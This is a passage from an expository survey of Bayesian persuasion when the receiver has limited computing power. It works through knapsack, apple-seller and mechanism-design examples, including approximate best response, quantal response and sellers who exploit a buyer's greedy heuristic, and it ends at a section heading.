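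To capture this value, Halpern and Pass let the decision maker choose an algorithm M instead of an action. The utility u_M includes the cost of running the algorithm. They also enlarge the set of states so that the decision maker can be uncertain about how long an algorithm takes and whether its answers are right. This requires "impossible" states, such as one in which a composite number is prime, because someone who hasn't done the calculation can't rule them out. If q is what the message reveals, the value of the message is

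E[ sup_M E[u_M | q] ] − sup_M E[u_M],

where sup_M means the highest expected utility that any available algorithm can reach or approach. This is the usual formula for the value of information, applied to a larger set of states.

Under this approach, the advice can change the greedy buyer's belief about how good the greedy bundle is compared with the bundles the buyer has not examined. The buyer might also suspect that a seller who earns a commission on Y would recommend Y even if a better bundle existed. The buyer would be right, but still wouldn't know which bundle is better.

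The value of computational help depends on how well the receiver would do alone. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, the decision maker earns 10 for correctly saying whether a number is prime and 1 for passing. If primes and composites are equally likely, a reliable fast test is worth close to 9. If the number is drawn at random from those below 2⁴⁰, the test is worth very little, because nearly all such numbers are composite and always answering "not prime" already earns close to 10.

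Messages can also contain information that takes the receiver too much computation to extract. Halpern and Pass describe a decision maker who gains 100 by correctly guessing which of a hundred numbers an informant has in mind. The informant sends the product of two large primes and will reveal the number only if the decision maker factors the product. This conversation is worth 99 if computation takes no effort, since a blind guess already has an expected value of 1. It is worth little or nothing if factoring takes too much effort.

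None of these informants has a stake in the decision. Anyone given the combination can also test it by trying to open the safe. The buyer of "Y and B1" can check that the bundle is worth 9, but has no comparable way to test whether 9 is the most they could get.

### Following the advice on average

The published condition closest to obedience relative to the receiver's own procedure is Fujii and Sakaue's CCE-persuasiveness. The initials stand for coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to follow a mediator's recommendations before they hear them. Fujii and Sakaue's example is an investor who can either build a portfolio alone or buy an investment trust and leave the choice of stocks to its manager. The manager is the sender, and the signaling scheme is the manager's investment policy. The investor buys the trust if, on average, it does at least as well as the best portfolio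 under the prior. The manager's program is

maximize Σ_ω Σ_a μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω)

subject to Σ_ω Σ_a μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) u(a, ω) ≥ C, where C = max_a Σ_ω μ₀(ω) u(a, ω).

A single constraint replaces the separate constraints for each pair of actions. This gives the manager more freedom, because good recommendations in some states can make up for bad ones in others. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely. Shares pay 3 in a boom and nothing in a slump, a bond pays 1 in either case, and the manager's fund always pays 0.2. Acting alone, the investor buys shares and expects 1.5. A trust that holds shares in a boom and the manager's fund in a slump pays 1.6 on average, so the investor buys the trust. If the investor could hear each recommendation and then choose freely, advice to buy the manager's fund would reveal a slump, and the investor would buy the bond instead.

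*Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (2019) earlier introduced a similar condition, ex ante persuasiveness, for several receivers who get private messages and then play a game with one another. It gave a polynomial-time method for finding the sender's best scheme with two receivers and showed that the problem is NP-hard with three.

However, CCE-persuasiveness does not describe which advice the greedy buyer accepts. In the knapsack example, C is 10, so "Y and B1" fails the condition even though the greedy buyer accepts it. The condition compares the advice with the exact optimum under the prior, which a receiver facing an intractable problem can't find. If the receiver can still act after hearing the message, the condition also permits advice that a receiver using even a weak procedure would reject, such as recommending the fund in a slump.

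Fujii and Sakaue's approximation theorem has a similar limitation. Linear programming duality attaches a price y ≥ 0 to the constraint on the receiver's utility. At a given price, the sender can treat each state separately, looking for the action with the highest v(a, ω) + y·u(a, ω). The theorem assumes a polynomial-time routine, called an oracle, that for every state and every y returns a feasible action a such that

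v(a, ω) + y·u(a, ω) ≥ α·v(b, ω) + y·u(b, ω) for every feasible action b.

Given such an oracle and bounds on the optimal payoff, the sender can compute in polynomial time a CCE-persuasive scheme that earns at least α − ε times the optimal payoff, for any ε between 0 and α. The algorithm runs a binary search for the optimal payoff, calling the oracle during the search. These calls identify only polynomially many actions, and solving a small linear program over those actions gives the scheme.

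The factor α applies only to the sender's utility, so the oracle has no room for error on the receiver's. Rearranging the inequality gives

u(b, ω) − u(a, ω) ≤ [v(a, ω) − α·v(b, ω)] / y ≤ V / y,

where V is the sender's highest possible utility and utilities are non-negative. Suppose the receiver's utilities are whole numbers, and choose y larger than V. Then no action can beat a by as much as 1, so a is exactly the receiver's best action in state ω. The oracle must therefore solve the receiver's problem exactly whenever the state is known. For a knapsack buyer who knows the value of every item, no polynomial-time oracle can do this unless P equals NP.

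In the applications Fujii and Sakaue list, the receiver's problem is easy to solve when the state is known. An exact oracle exists if both parties have additive utilities over the elements of a matroid or additive costs over the roads of a route. If the sender's utility is monotone submodular and the receiver's is additive on a matroid, an oracle exists with α = 1 − 1/e.

The proof can be adapted to a knapsack buyer with a weaker guarantee, although the paper does not include this adaptation. Suppose the oracle comes within a factor α of the best value of the whole sum, v + y·u. The same duality argument then produces a scheme that earns the sender nearly α times the best payoff but guarantees the receiver only α·C. With a budget and additive utilities, rounding methods bring α as close to 1 as the sender likes.

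Sometimes the receiver's choice is hard only because of uncertainty. In Camara's logic puzzle, for example, the receiver's best choice is easy once the drawn clause is known. A clause involves only two variables, so if the sender's utility is additive over decisions, an oracle can try all four settings of those variables and give the sender's preferred answer in every other decision. But the program also contains C, the largest share of clauses that any single set of answers satisfies, which is NP-hard to compute. The proof treats C as a fixed number, so the sender could replace it with the share satisfied by the answers that the receiver's own procedure finds under the prior. The algorithm should then produce a scheme that a computationally limited receiver would agree in advance to follow.

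### The revelation principle when computation is limited

Economists also use a revelation principle in mechanism design, the study of rules for collective decisions such as auctions and votes. Agents report private information to a center, which chooses an outcome by a rule it has announced. If an agent gains by misreporting under some rule, the center can build that misreport into the rule, so that the agent gets the same outcome by telling the truth. The center therefore loses nothing by considering only rules under which agents tell the truth, provided that the agent would have found the misreport.

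Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) challenged that assumption in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*. Conitzer (2006) sets out the proof in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* with a graph problem, restated here in terms of projects. A center must choose k projects, and some pairs of projects conflict. Two agents care about the outcome.

- The first agent usually has a favorite selection. Getting it is worth 4 to the agent if it is free of conflicts and 3 if it is not. Any other selection is worth 1 if it is free of conflicts and 0 if it is not.
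- The first agent may instead have no favorite, and then every conflict-free selection is worth 1 and every other selection 0.
- The second agent gets 2 from a selection that contains a conflict and 0 from any other. The center already knows this.

The center wants to maximize the agents' total utility, without payments or randomization. If the first agent reports a favorite, the center should choose it. If it reports having none, a selection with a conflict gives a total of 2, while a conflict-free one gives 1. But if a conflict-free selection exists and the center does not choose one, an agent without a favorite can gain by naming a conflict-free selection as its favorite. The best truthful rule must therefore find a conflict-free selection whenever one exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

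Suppose instead that the center uses an untruthful rule that picks a selection with a conflict whenever the first agent reports no favorite. The center's task is then easy, but an agent who wants to lie has to find the conflict-free selection, which is an NP-complete problem. If the agent succeeds, the total is 1, the same as under the best truthful rule. If the agent fails, the total is 2, so the untruthful rule does better.

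Conitzer points out that the revelation principle remains true, but its assumptions do not hold for agents with limited computing power. The example also relies on worst-case hardness, which may rarely arise. In the same thesis, Conitzer gives an impossibility result which suggests that anyone is unlikely to be able to design a voting rule that is usually hard to manipulate.

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) study agents who can compute, but whose utility depends on the complexity of the program they choose to run as well as on the outcome. The revelation principle then fails because reporting everything one knows may lower utility too much. Suppose two players hold long strings of bits that are either identical or agree in at most k places. A mediator who sees the first k + 1 bits of each string can tell whether the strings match. If the players lose their payoff for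 sending more than k + 1 bits, they can succeed by sending only those bits, but a rule that asks for the full strings would leave them with nothing.

Halpern and Pass also consider a designer who recommends a program to a player. Finding a better program takes effort, so the player may reasonably keep the recommended one if the possible gain is worth less than the effort of searching. Adapted to persuasion, this means a receiver follows advice unless some procedure would find a better action and the gain would outweigh the effort of running the procedure. If finding "B1 and B2" would take the knapsack buyer time and trouble worth more than 1, accepting "Y and B1" is the right decision.

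This version of obedience depends on when the receiver chooses a procedure. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know which program is best and how much computation each one takes. For any message, some program prints the best bundle with almost no computation, so a receiver who could pick that program after hearing the message would have no computational problem. A receiver who must choose one procedure before hearing the message cannot do this. Halpern and Pass note that in ordinary games a strategy that is best on average is also best given each piece of private information, and that this equivalence fails when computation lowers a player's payoff. A receiver's best overall plan may therefore be to follow all advice, even if the advice violates obedience after every message.

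The criticisms from mechanism design apply only partly to persuasion, because the parties have different roles. In both fields, the revelation principle works by having the designer carry out a player's optimization in advance. A sender who knows the receiver's heuristic and can run it can still predict the action that follows each message. The difficulty in the X1 and X2 example came from merging messages, which has no direct counterpart in mechanism design. Yang and Zhang also do without the revelation principle, for receivers who may choose any action close enough to the best.

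Conitzer and Sandholm's idea of leaving a hard problem to the other party also applies to the seller of Y. If nothing is uncertain, the seller loses nothing by recommending "Y and B1", since a buyer who can find B1 and B2 would never have bought Y anyway. But a message that carries information can hurt the seller. If the seller discloses the state to mislead a greedy buyer, and the buyer turns out to be exact, the seller may lose a sale that a vaguer message would have secured.

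Their conclusion about welfare does not apply to persuasion games. The center in their example wants to maximize total utility, so total utility rises when the agent fails to find the lie. A sender in a persuasion game pursues its own utility. When the knapsack buyer fails to find the best bundle, the seller can earn a commission at the buyer's expense.

Advice may also affect how hard the receiver searches. The acceptance condition leaves this out because it assumes that the receiver always runs the whole procedure. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* models agents who must work out their own preferences, and treats this deliberation as part of each agent's strategy. In a persuasion game of that kind, a buyer who would have found B1 and B2 after another ten minutes might stop searching as soon as the seller offers a bundle worth 9.

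## Receivers who choose something close to the best

A sender often doesn't know which procedure the receiver uses, and may know only that the receiver's choice falls short of the best response by less than some amount δ, the slack. Published work on this case studies approximate response in general, without modeling the receiver's computation, so its results apply whatever causes the shortfall. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, list inability to find the optimal response as one possible cause.

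With belief μ, the receiver may take any action in the δ-best-response set

B_δ(μ) = { a : E_μ[u(a, ω)] > max_b E_μ[u(b, ω)] − δ }.

This set often contains several actions, and the sender may care a great deal which of them the receiver takes. The sender's pessimistic value is the most that the sender can guarantee if the receiver always takes the one that is worst for the sender:

max_π Σₘ Pr(m) · min_{a ∈ B_δ(μₘ)} E[v(a, ω) | m].

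The optimistic value replaces the min with a max. It measures how much a sender could gain if the receiver always chose, among the actions close to the best, the one the sender prefers. If the receiver always chooses the best action, the sender's value lies between the two.

Suppose the apple buyer has a slack of 0.1. If a labeled apple is good with probability p, buying it is worth 2p − 1 and walking away is worth 0. If the buyer uses this slack against the seller, the buyer is certain to buy only when 2p − 1 is at least 0.1, so at least 55 percent of the labeled apples must be good. Since a third of all apples are good, the seller can label at most (1/3)/0.55, or about 60.6 percent, of all apples. If the buyer uses the slack in the seller's favor, the share of labeled apples that are good only has to be above 45 percent, and the seller can sell arbitrarily close to (1/3)/0.45, or about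 74.1 percent, of all apples.

| How the buyer uses a slack of 0.1 | Good apples among those labeled | Sale probability |
|---|---|---|
| Against the seller, after every message | 55% | 0.606 |
| Not at all (exact response) | 50% | 0.667 |
| For the seller, after every message | 45% | 0.741 |
| Against the seller, with the limit holding only on average | 82% | 0.250 |

For a general δ, the pessimistic value is 2/(3(1 + δ)) and the optimistic value is 2/(3(1 − δ)). The optimistic value reaches 1 at δ = 1/3, where the seller can sell every apple without disclosing anything.

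The scheme that was nearly optimal against an exact buyer guarantees no sales to a buyer with a slack of 0.1. It labels 49.9 percent of the bad apples "probably good", which makes buying better than walking away by only about 0.001, so this buyer may refuse every time. To guarantee sales, the seller has to make buying better by more than 0.1, which means giving that label to only about 41 percent of the bad apples.

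Slack also means that information can hurt the receiver, though by no more than δ. Compared with walking away, a buyer who makes the seller's preferred choice whenever the slack allows it loses almost 0.1 on each purchase, or about 0.074 on average over all apples.

### Slack after every message and slack on average

The last row of the table describes a buyer who may make large mistakes as long as they are rare. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that this kind of slack is much more costly for the seller. Let g be what the buyer would gain by always following the label, averaged over all apples. The seller then labels a share 2/3 − g of the apples, and the buyer can refuse a random fraction δ/g of these before the average loss reaches δ. Sales are therefore

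(2/3 − g)(1 − δ/g),

which is largest at g = √(2δ/3). For δ = 0.1 this gives 0.250, barely more than the 0.233 that full disclosure would guarantee. Lin and Chen prove that no scheme can guarantee more.

When the receiver's shortfall from the best choice is limited only on average, the seller's loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the limit, δ, so it is large even when δ is small. With δ = 0.01, the seller can guarantee sales of only 0.513, compared with 0.660 if the same limit holds after every message. An approximation ratio limits the shortfall after every message because it holds on every instance. A method that finds the best response 99 percent of the time but may fail badly otherwise limits the shortfall only on average.

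### Messages that stand for sets of actions

When the receiver is exact, the sender can merge all the messages that lead to the same action. When the receiver only chooses something close to the best, merging can hurt a pessimistic sender. For example, action a may be the only one within the slack after one message, while both a and b are within it after another. If the sender merges the two messages, the receiver may be free to choose b every time.

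Yang and Zhang show how much the sender can lose in an example with two actions and three states. In state 0, both parties get 1 if the receiver takes action 0, and in state 1, both get 1 if the receiver takes action 1. Otherwise both get 0, including in the third state, which has a tiny probability ε. The slack is 1. If the sender uses three messages to disclose the state, the wrong action in state 0 or 1 falls short of the best one by exactly 1. The strict inequality in the definition excludes that action, so the sender gets 1 − ε.

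With only two messages, at least one must cover more than one state. After such a message, the worse action falls short of the better one by less than 1, so the receiver may take it. The sender can then guarantee at most (1 − ε)/2. As ε shrinks, any scheme that only recommends an action loses half of the attainable payoff, an additive loss of 1/2, even though the sender and receiver want the same thing.

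The example is extreme because the slack covers everything the receiver has at stake. But a factor of 2 can also arise with a slack of 0.1, although Yang and Zhang do not give such a case. Suppose states 0 and 1 have probability 0.04 each, and the state in which nothing matters has probability 0.92. Full disclosure still leads the receiver to the right action and gives the sender 0.08. With only two messages, at least one is sent so often in the state where nothing matters that neither action is ahead by 0.1 when the receiver sees it. The sender can then guarantee only 0.04, which is again half the payoff, though the amount lost is small.

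The optimistic value, which assumes the receiver picks whichever near-best action the sender prefers, does not have this problem. Chen and Lin (2023) show in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* that if an action is within δ of the best after each of several messages, it is also within δ of the best after those messages are merged into one. The sender therefore still needs only one message per action.

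For the pessimistic value, Yang and Zhang prove that the sender needs at most one message for each pair (A, a*), where A is the set of actions the receiver might take and a* is the one that is best for the receiver. Merging two messages with the same pair leaves A unchanged, and it can't hurt the sender, because the receiver now has to take the same action in both cases instead of the action that is worst for the sender in each. With five actions there are up to 80 pairs, and with forty there are about 22 trillion.

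Yang and Zhang turn this into a linear program that is small enough to solve when there are few actions. For problems with few states, they give another algorithm. Like Fujii and Sakaue's, it divides the space of beliefs into cells, but it adds boundaries where one action is better than another by exactly δ. With n actions and m states, there are at most n^(O(m)) cells, and the pair (A, a*) is the same throughout each cell. Neighboring cells differ by one action in A or by the choice of a*, so the algorithm can start with the pair at the prior and make one change at a time to find every pair that occurs at some belief.

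When there are many states and many actions, computing the pessimistic value exactly is NP-hard. Yang and Zhang prove this with a version of the subset-sum problem: given n integers that add up to 0, do some n/2 of them also add up to 0? Each integer becomes a state, and all states are equally likely. The utilities punish the sender for three kinds of posterior:

- If any state has a probability above 2/n, the receiver may take an action that gives the sender nothing.
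- If any state that remains possible has a probability below 2/n, the receiver may take an action that gives the sender less than 1/2.
- If the integers, weighted by their probabilities, do not balance at 0, the receiver has an action that gains from the imbalance at the sender's expense.

The sender can therefore reach a payoff of 1/2 only with posteriors uniform over exactly n/2 integers that sum to 0. Finding the sender's optimal payoff solves the puzzle.

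Yang and Zhang also give an approximation scheme that comes within any additive error ε of the optimum. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, with an exponent proportional to log n / ε². For ten actions and an error of 0.1, the number of messages it uses may be proportional to m to a power above 3,700, so the scheme is only of theoretical interest.

In this work, too, the sender's problem is the computationally hard one. The receiver could find the best response by checking each of the n actions, and the algorithms take the list of actions as input. When the actions are bundles of goods, their number grows exponentially with the number of goods, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of actions is exponential in the number of goods.

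### How far the sender's payoff can move

Chen and Lin prove that a small slack changes the sender's attainable payoff only a little if the receiver's problem satisfies two conditions. Every state must have a unique best action, which is better than every other by at least Δ, and every action must be the unique best one in some state. Let μ_min be the prior probability of the least likely state, and let the sender's utility range from 0 to 1. If δ is less than μ_min·Δ, the pessimistic and optimistic values are both within

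δ / (μ_min·Δ)

of the sender's value with an exact receiver.

The proof generalizes the apple seller's margin. The sender takes the best scheme for an exact receiver and, with a small probability α, replaces its recommendation with the receiver's best action in the true state. This lowers the sender's payoff by at most α and makes each recommended action better for the receiver than any alternative by at least α·μ_min·Δ. If α is slightly above the bound, no other action is within the slack. The same change can turn any scheme that relies on the slack into an obedient one that gives the sender nearly the same payoff, which limits how high the optimistic value can be.

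In the apple example, μ_min is 1/3 and Δ is 1, so the bound is 0.3 for a slack of 0.1. The actual changes are 0.061 and 0.074.

Without these conditions, even a tiny slack can reduce the sender's expected payoff to 0. Chen and Lin's example has two equally likely states. The sender gets 1 if the receiver takes action 1 in state 1, the receiver gets 1 for taking action 2 in state 2, and all other payoffs are 0. An exact receiver who learns that the state is 1 is indifferent and takes action 1 because the sender prefers it, so the sender's expected payoff is 1/2. But action 2 is never worse for the receiver, so a receiver with any slack may always take it, and the sender then gets 0.

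Gan and colleagues study the same question in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a random mix of actions and a follower observes the mix and responds. In their robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader gets the pessimistic value. The bound on the leader's loss depends on the game's inducibility gap, G. This is the largest number such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a mix that makes that action better for the follower than any other by at least G. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than G, the leader loses at most δ/G. Once δ reaches G, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly as δ increases.

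The prior does not appear in this bound because the leader can choose any mix. But a sender's posteriors must average to the prior, so if a state is unlikely, the sender is limited in how much margin it can give to the actions that suit that state.

Gan and colleagues also construct a game in which preparing for the wrong follower lowers the leader's guarantee. The best mix against an exact follower and the best mix against a follower who might do anything each guarantee at least 1/4 less than the robust mix. However, with n follower actions, it is NP-hard to find a mix that comes within 1/(2n) of the best guarantee. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) considers several followers, who may settle on any approximate equilibrium among themselves.

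Lin and Chen bring the gap G to persuasion, with weaker conditions than in their earlier paper. They require only that no action have a substitute, either another action or a random mix of others, that does at least as well under every belief. It follows that, for some G > 0, each action is better than all others by at least G under some belief. Let p₀ be the prior probability of the least likely state. If the sender's utility lies between −B and B and δ is less than G·p₀/2, both values are within

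2B(1 + 2/p₀) · δ/G

of the exact value. For a utility between 0 and 1, subtracting 1/2 gives B = 1/2, and the bound becomes (1 + 2/p₀)·δ/G. In the apple example this is 0.7, which is too large to be informative. The advantage of the theorem is that it allows more actions than states.

If slack is limited only on average, Lin and Chen's bound on the sender's gain stays the same, but the possible loss grows with the square root of δ. They use average slack to describe a receiver who learns over many rounds, where δ is the receiver's average regret. The bound on the sender's gain then holds only if the receiver also could not have done much better by consistently replacing one of its choices with another.

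### Random mistakes

Another approach is to model the receiver's mistakes as random. In the quantal response model, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, better actions are more likely but no action is certain. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, apply it to persuasion with two actions. For the apple buyer, the model gives

Pr(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1))),

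where β measures how closely the buyer approaches exact response. At β = 0 the buyer tosses a fair coin, and as β grows without limit the buyer becomes exact.

Suppose β is 5. If the seller labels half of the bad apples "probably good", as it would for an exact buyer, this buyer is indifferent after seeing that label and buys only half the time. The overall sale probability is about 0.34. Because the buyer makes mistakes, the seller does better by disclosing more. The best scheme labels only 24 percent of the bad apples "probably good", which raises the share of good apples under that label to 68 percent and the overall sale probability to 0.42.

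Feng and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. The best scheme then pools the states most favorable to the sender's preferred action into one message and reveals the rest, though it may split one state at the threshold. The less rational the receiver, the fewer states the sender pools. A sender who doesn't know β can use the best scheme of this form for an exact receiver and still earn at least half of what they could earn if they knew β. If the sender's payoff does depend on the state, no scheme guarantees any fixed fraction of that amount for all values of β, even with two states.

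Quantal response is a form of average slack, but the slack can grow with the number of actions. Lin and Chen show that with n actions and receiver utilities between 0 and 1, the slack is at most (1 + log(nβ))/β. For example, suppose one bundle is worth 1, every other bundle is worth 0.5, and β = 20. With only one other bundle, the receiver picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. With 2⁴⁰ others, the receiver is about 50 million times as likely to pick an inferior bundle as the best one. So a buyer who makes few mistakes between two apples may, with the same β, almost never pick the best bundle.

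### From an approximation ratio to slack

If utilities are non-negative and the receiver's procedure has an approximation ratio of ρ, its choice falls short of the best by at most (1 − ρ) times the best attainable value. The maximum of this bound over all beliefs gives a single slack δ that holds for every message. The bound also applies to a receiver who accepts a recommendation whenever it is at least as good as the procedure's choice.

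A knapsack buyer can make δ as small as they like by computing for longer. For the town that places flood sensors, the greedy rule leaves a slack of up to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the optimum. For the foundation whose projects conflict, the slack can be nearly the whole value of the best selection.

Even a very good ratio may leave a wide range of possible payoffs for the sender, because the ratio applies to the whole bundle and the sender may care about only a small part of it. Suppose the apple buyer also fills a basket with other goods, and the best basket is worth 200. A procedure that guarantees 99 percent of the optimum leaves a slack of about 2. The apple changes the basket's value by at most 1, so taking it and leaving it are both within the slack, whatever the buyer believes about the apple. The seller's pessimistic value is therefore 0 and the optimistic value is 1. The buyer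 would need a guarantee of about 99.95 percent to bring the slack back to 0.1 and the sale probability back to between 0.606 and 0.741.

### Many actions with tiny gaps between them

Chen and Lin's bound is not useful when there are exponentially many actions. It requires a separate state for every action, so with 2⁴⁰ bundles the least likely state has a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. The bound then applies only if the slack is below about a trillionth of the range of the receiver's utility. The sender cannot shorten the list by dropping bundles that are never the best choice because, as Gan and colleagues point out, a follower with slack may still choose such an action.

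Lin and Chen's bound does not need so many states, but with few states the gap G has to be small. With two states, each action's expected utility is a straight line in the belief. Suppose each of K actions is the best by at least G at some belief. For each neighboring pair, the difference in slope times the distance between those two beliefs must be at least 2G. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the slope differences add up to at most 2 and the distances to at most 1. It follows that G is at most 1/(K − 1)², which is about a millionth for a thousand actions.

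The bound can still hold with more states. In the earlier crate example, a prize is equally likely to be in any of n crates, and the buyer has a fixed allowance. Only bundles that leave too little money for another crate need to count as actions, since the buyer can add crates to any other bundle until nothing more is affordable. For any such bundle S, suppose the prize is certain to be in S and equally likely to be in each of its crates. Buying S then wins the prize for certain, while any other bundle that counts as an action lacks at least one of these crates and so has at least a 1/n chance of missing the prize. The gap G is therefore at least 1/n, however many bundles there are.

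Since p₀ is also 1/n, Lin and Chen's bound becomes (1 + 2n)·n·δ, for δ below 1/(2n²). With forty crates this is 3,240δ, so a slack of 0.00001 changes the seller's attainable payoff by at most about 0.03. The rounding method for knapsack can achieve this slack, and for n crates it can achieve a slack of 1/n³ in polynomial time. So even though the seller's messages can make the buyer's exact choice NP-hard, the standard theory still gives nearly the right value for what the seller can attain. (This application to bundles is not in Lin and Chen's paper.)

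The same argument doesn't work when the receiver can't compute a good approximation either. With two or more states, p₀ is at most 1/2, and G can't exceed the best attainable value. The theorem therefore requires a slack of less than a quarter of that value. In submodular choice, the greedy rule may fall short of the best value by 37 percent, which is always too much. The guarantee for conflicting projects is even weaker.

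Some receivers may do far better than their procedure guarantees, and the sender could then use a smaller δ. The pessimistic and optimistic values are also calculated as if the receiver could pick any action within the slack, but an actual procedure picks a particular one. For the buyer with the basket worth 200, the two values are 0 and 1, but a seller who knew the buyer's rule could work out which messages lead the buyer to include the apple.

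## Senders who know the receiver's heuristic

A seller who knows the buyer's procedure can predict what the buyer will do after every message. Suppose the procedure turns a belief μ into the action H(μ). A message that leads to μ then gives the seller an expected payoff of

v̂(μ) = E_μ[v(H(μ), ω)].

The seller wants the scheme with the highest average v̂, and Bayes' rule still requires the posteriors to average to the prior. The standard problem is the same, except that the best response replaces H(μ), so the standard method still works. With two states, the seller plots v̂ against the probability of one of them. A scheme with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior, and its payoff is the height of the line between them at the prior. The best scheme maximizes this height, and a third message can't increase it.

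No published analysis appears to address this problem for a receiver who fills a knapsack by a heuristic. Fujii and Sakaue let the receiver choose bundles but assume the choice is optimal. In the two made-up examples below, a buyer can carry a weight of 10, and the seller earns a commission if the buyer takes item S. The prior probability that S is good is 0.3. The buyer knows the weights and all the other values, and ties go in the seller's favor.

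### True information that harms the buyer

In the first example, S weighs 1 and is worth 2 if good and nothing if bad. The only other item, R, weighs 10 and is worth 10, so the buyer can't carry both. An exact buyer always takes R, so no message will sell S.

Now suppose the buyer is greedy and takes items in order of expected value per unit of weight. R scores 1, and S scores 2p when the buyer believes that S is good with probability p. Under the prior, S scores 0.6, so the buyer takes R and gets 10. Once p reaches 1/2, the buyer takes S first, has no room left for R, and ends up with an item worth 1 in expectation.

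The seller therefore wants to bring p to 1/2 as often as possible. The best scheme announces "S looks good" whenever S is good, and 3/7 of the time when S is bad. The announcement comes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and it is right half the time. S sells with probability 0.6, and the buyer's expected value is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6,

compared with 10 if the seller says nothing.

The buyer's beliefs are correct after every message. Even full disclosure would harm the buyer, who would take S whenever it was good and get 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 on average. An exact buyer would not be harmed this way, but this buyer gives up a large item after good news about a small one.

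The harm can be much greater. If a good S were worth 3.3, it would still score slightly less than R under the prior, and a buyer who heard nothing would still get 10. But the seller would only have to raise p to 0.303. S would then sell 99 percent of the time, and the buyer would get about 1.09.

In this example, the seller cannot change the choice of a buyer who uses the repaired greedy rule, which takes the better of the greedy bundle and the best single item. S is worth at most 2 and R is worth 10, so the buyer takes R after every message.

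### What the repaired rule leaves open

In the second example, S weighs 6 and is worth 12 if good and nothing if bad. Two rivals, B1 and B2, each weigh 5 and are worth 5. The buyer can carry both rivals or S alone.

An exact buyer takes S only if 12p is at least 10, that is, if p is at least 5/6. The seller can produce that belief with probability 0.3/(5/6) = 0.36. The buyer gets 10 whichever message comes, the same as with no message.

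A buyer who uses the repaired greedy rule gives S a score of 12p/6 = 2p and each rival a score of 1, so S again comes first once p reaches 1/2. At that point S is worth 6 and neither rival fits beside it. The buyer then compares S with the best single alternative, a rival worth 5, and keeps S. The comparison misses that the two rivals together are worth 10. S sells with probability 0.6, and the buyer gets

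0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6.

Full disclosure would have helped this buyer. S would have sold only when it was good, giving the buyer an expected value of 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.6.

The repaired rule limits the harm. Its approximation ratio is 1/2, and the best attainable value after a message is, on average, at least as high as it was under the prior. So under any scheme, the buyer gets on average at least half the value of the bundle that was best before any message.

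A seller can get close to that limit. Suppose S weighs 5.1 and is worth 16.9 if good. Under the prior, its expected value is 5.07, so it scores just under 1 and the buyer takes B1 and B2. Raising p from 0.300 to 0.302 puts S first. The seller can do this more than 99 percent of the time, and the buyer gets about 5.13 on average instead of 10. The message gives the buyer almost no information, but a tiny change in belief can reverse a greedy ranking.

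All these buyers start over after each message. A buyer who remembered the bundle found under the prior would see that B1 and B2 are still worth 10.

### How much the heuristic adds to the seller's gain

The table gives the probability that S sells, with the buyer's expected value in parentheses.

| Buyer | No message | Full disclosure | Seller's best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, exact or repaired greedy | 0 (10) | 0 (10) | 0 (10) |
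| First example, plain greedy | 0 (10) | 0.30 (7.6) | 0.60 (4.6) |
| Second example, exact | 0 (10) | 0.30 (10.6) | 0.36 (10) |
| Second example, repaired greedy | 0 (10) | 0.30 (10.6) | 0.60 (7.6) |

Let V₀ be the probability of a sale to an exact buyer who gets no message, V_E the highest probability the seller can reach with an exact buyer, and V_H the highest with a heuristic buyer. Then

V_H − V₀ = (V_E − V₀) + (V_H − V_E).

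The first term is the part of the gain due to information, since an exact buyer makes no mistakes for the seller to exploit. The second is the part due to the heuristic. With the plain greedy buyer in the first example, the terms are 0 and 0.6, so the seller's entire gain comes from the heuristic. With the repaired greedy buyer in the second example, they are 0.36 and 0.24.

The heuristic part still depends on the seller sending a message, because without one the heuristic buyers choose the same bundles as the exact buyer and S never sells.

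The heuristic part can also be negative. Suppose S weighs 10 and is worth 12 if good, and the only rival weighs 1 and is worth 2. An exact buyer takes S under the prior, because its expected value of 3.6 is more than 2, so the seller doesn't need a message. A plain greedy buyer scores the rival at 2 and S at no more than 1.2, so it never buys S.

### Finding the best scheme in larger problems

For a greedy buyer with many goods, the seller can adapt Fujii and Sakaue's method of dividing the beliefs into cells, although their paper does not do this. The boundaries now lie where two goods have the same expected value per unit of weight. Inside a cell the greedy ranking stays the same, so the buyer packs the same bundle, H_c. The seller runs the greedy rule once in each cell c and then solves a linear program. Its variables x_c(ω) give the probability that the state is ω and the seller sends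 the message for cell c:

maximize Σ_c Σ_ω x_c(ω) v(H_c, ω)

subject to Σ_ω x_c(ω) [u_i(ω)/w_i − u_j(ω)/w_j] ≥ 0 whenever good i ranks above good j in cell c,

and Σ_c x_c(ω) = μ₀(ω) for every state ω.

Here w_i is the weight of good i and u_i(ω) is its value in state ω. The ranking constraints replace the obedience constraints and ensure that each message leads to a belief in the right cell, whether or not H_c is a good choice for the buyer. One message per cell is enough, because merging two messages from the same cell gives another belief in that cell. For the repaired rule, the seller adds boundaries where the greedy bundle is worth the same as a single item.

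With a fixed number of states, the number of cells grows only polynomially in the number of goods, so the seller can find the best scheme in polynomial time. An exact buyer is harder to plan for, since predicting the response to a single message can require solving an NP-hard knapsack problem. With many states, the greedy buyer also becomes hard to plan for, because the greedy rule is exact when all goods weigh the same, and Fujii and Sakaue's hardness result for the sender then applies.

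### Sellers who change prices or weights

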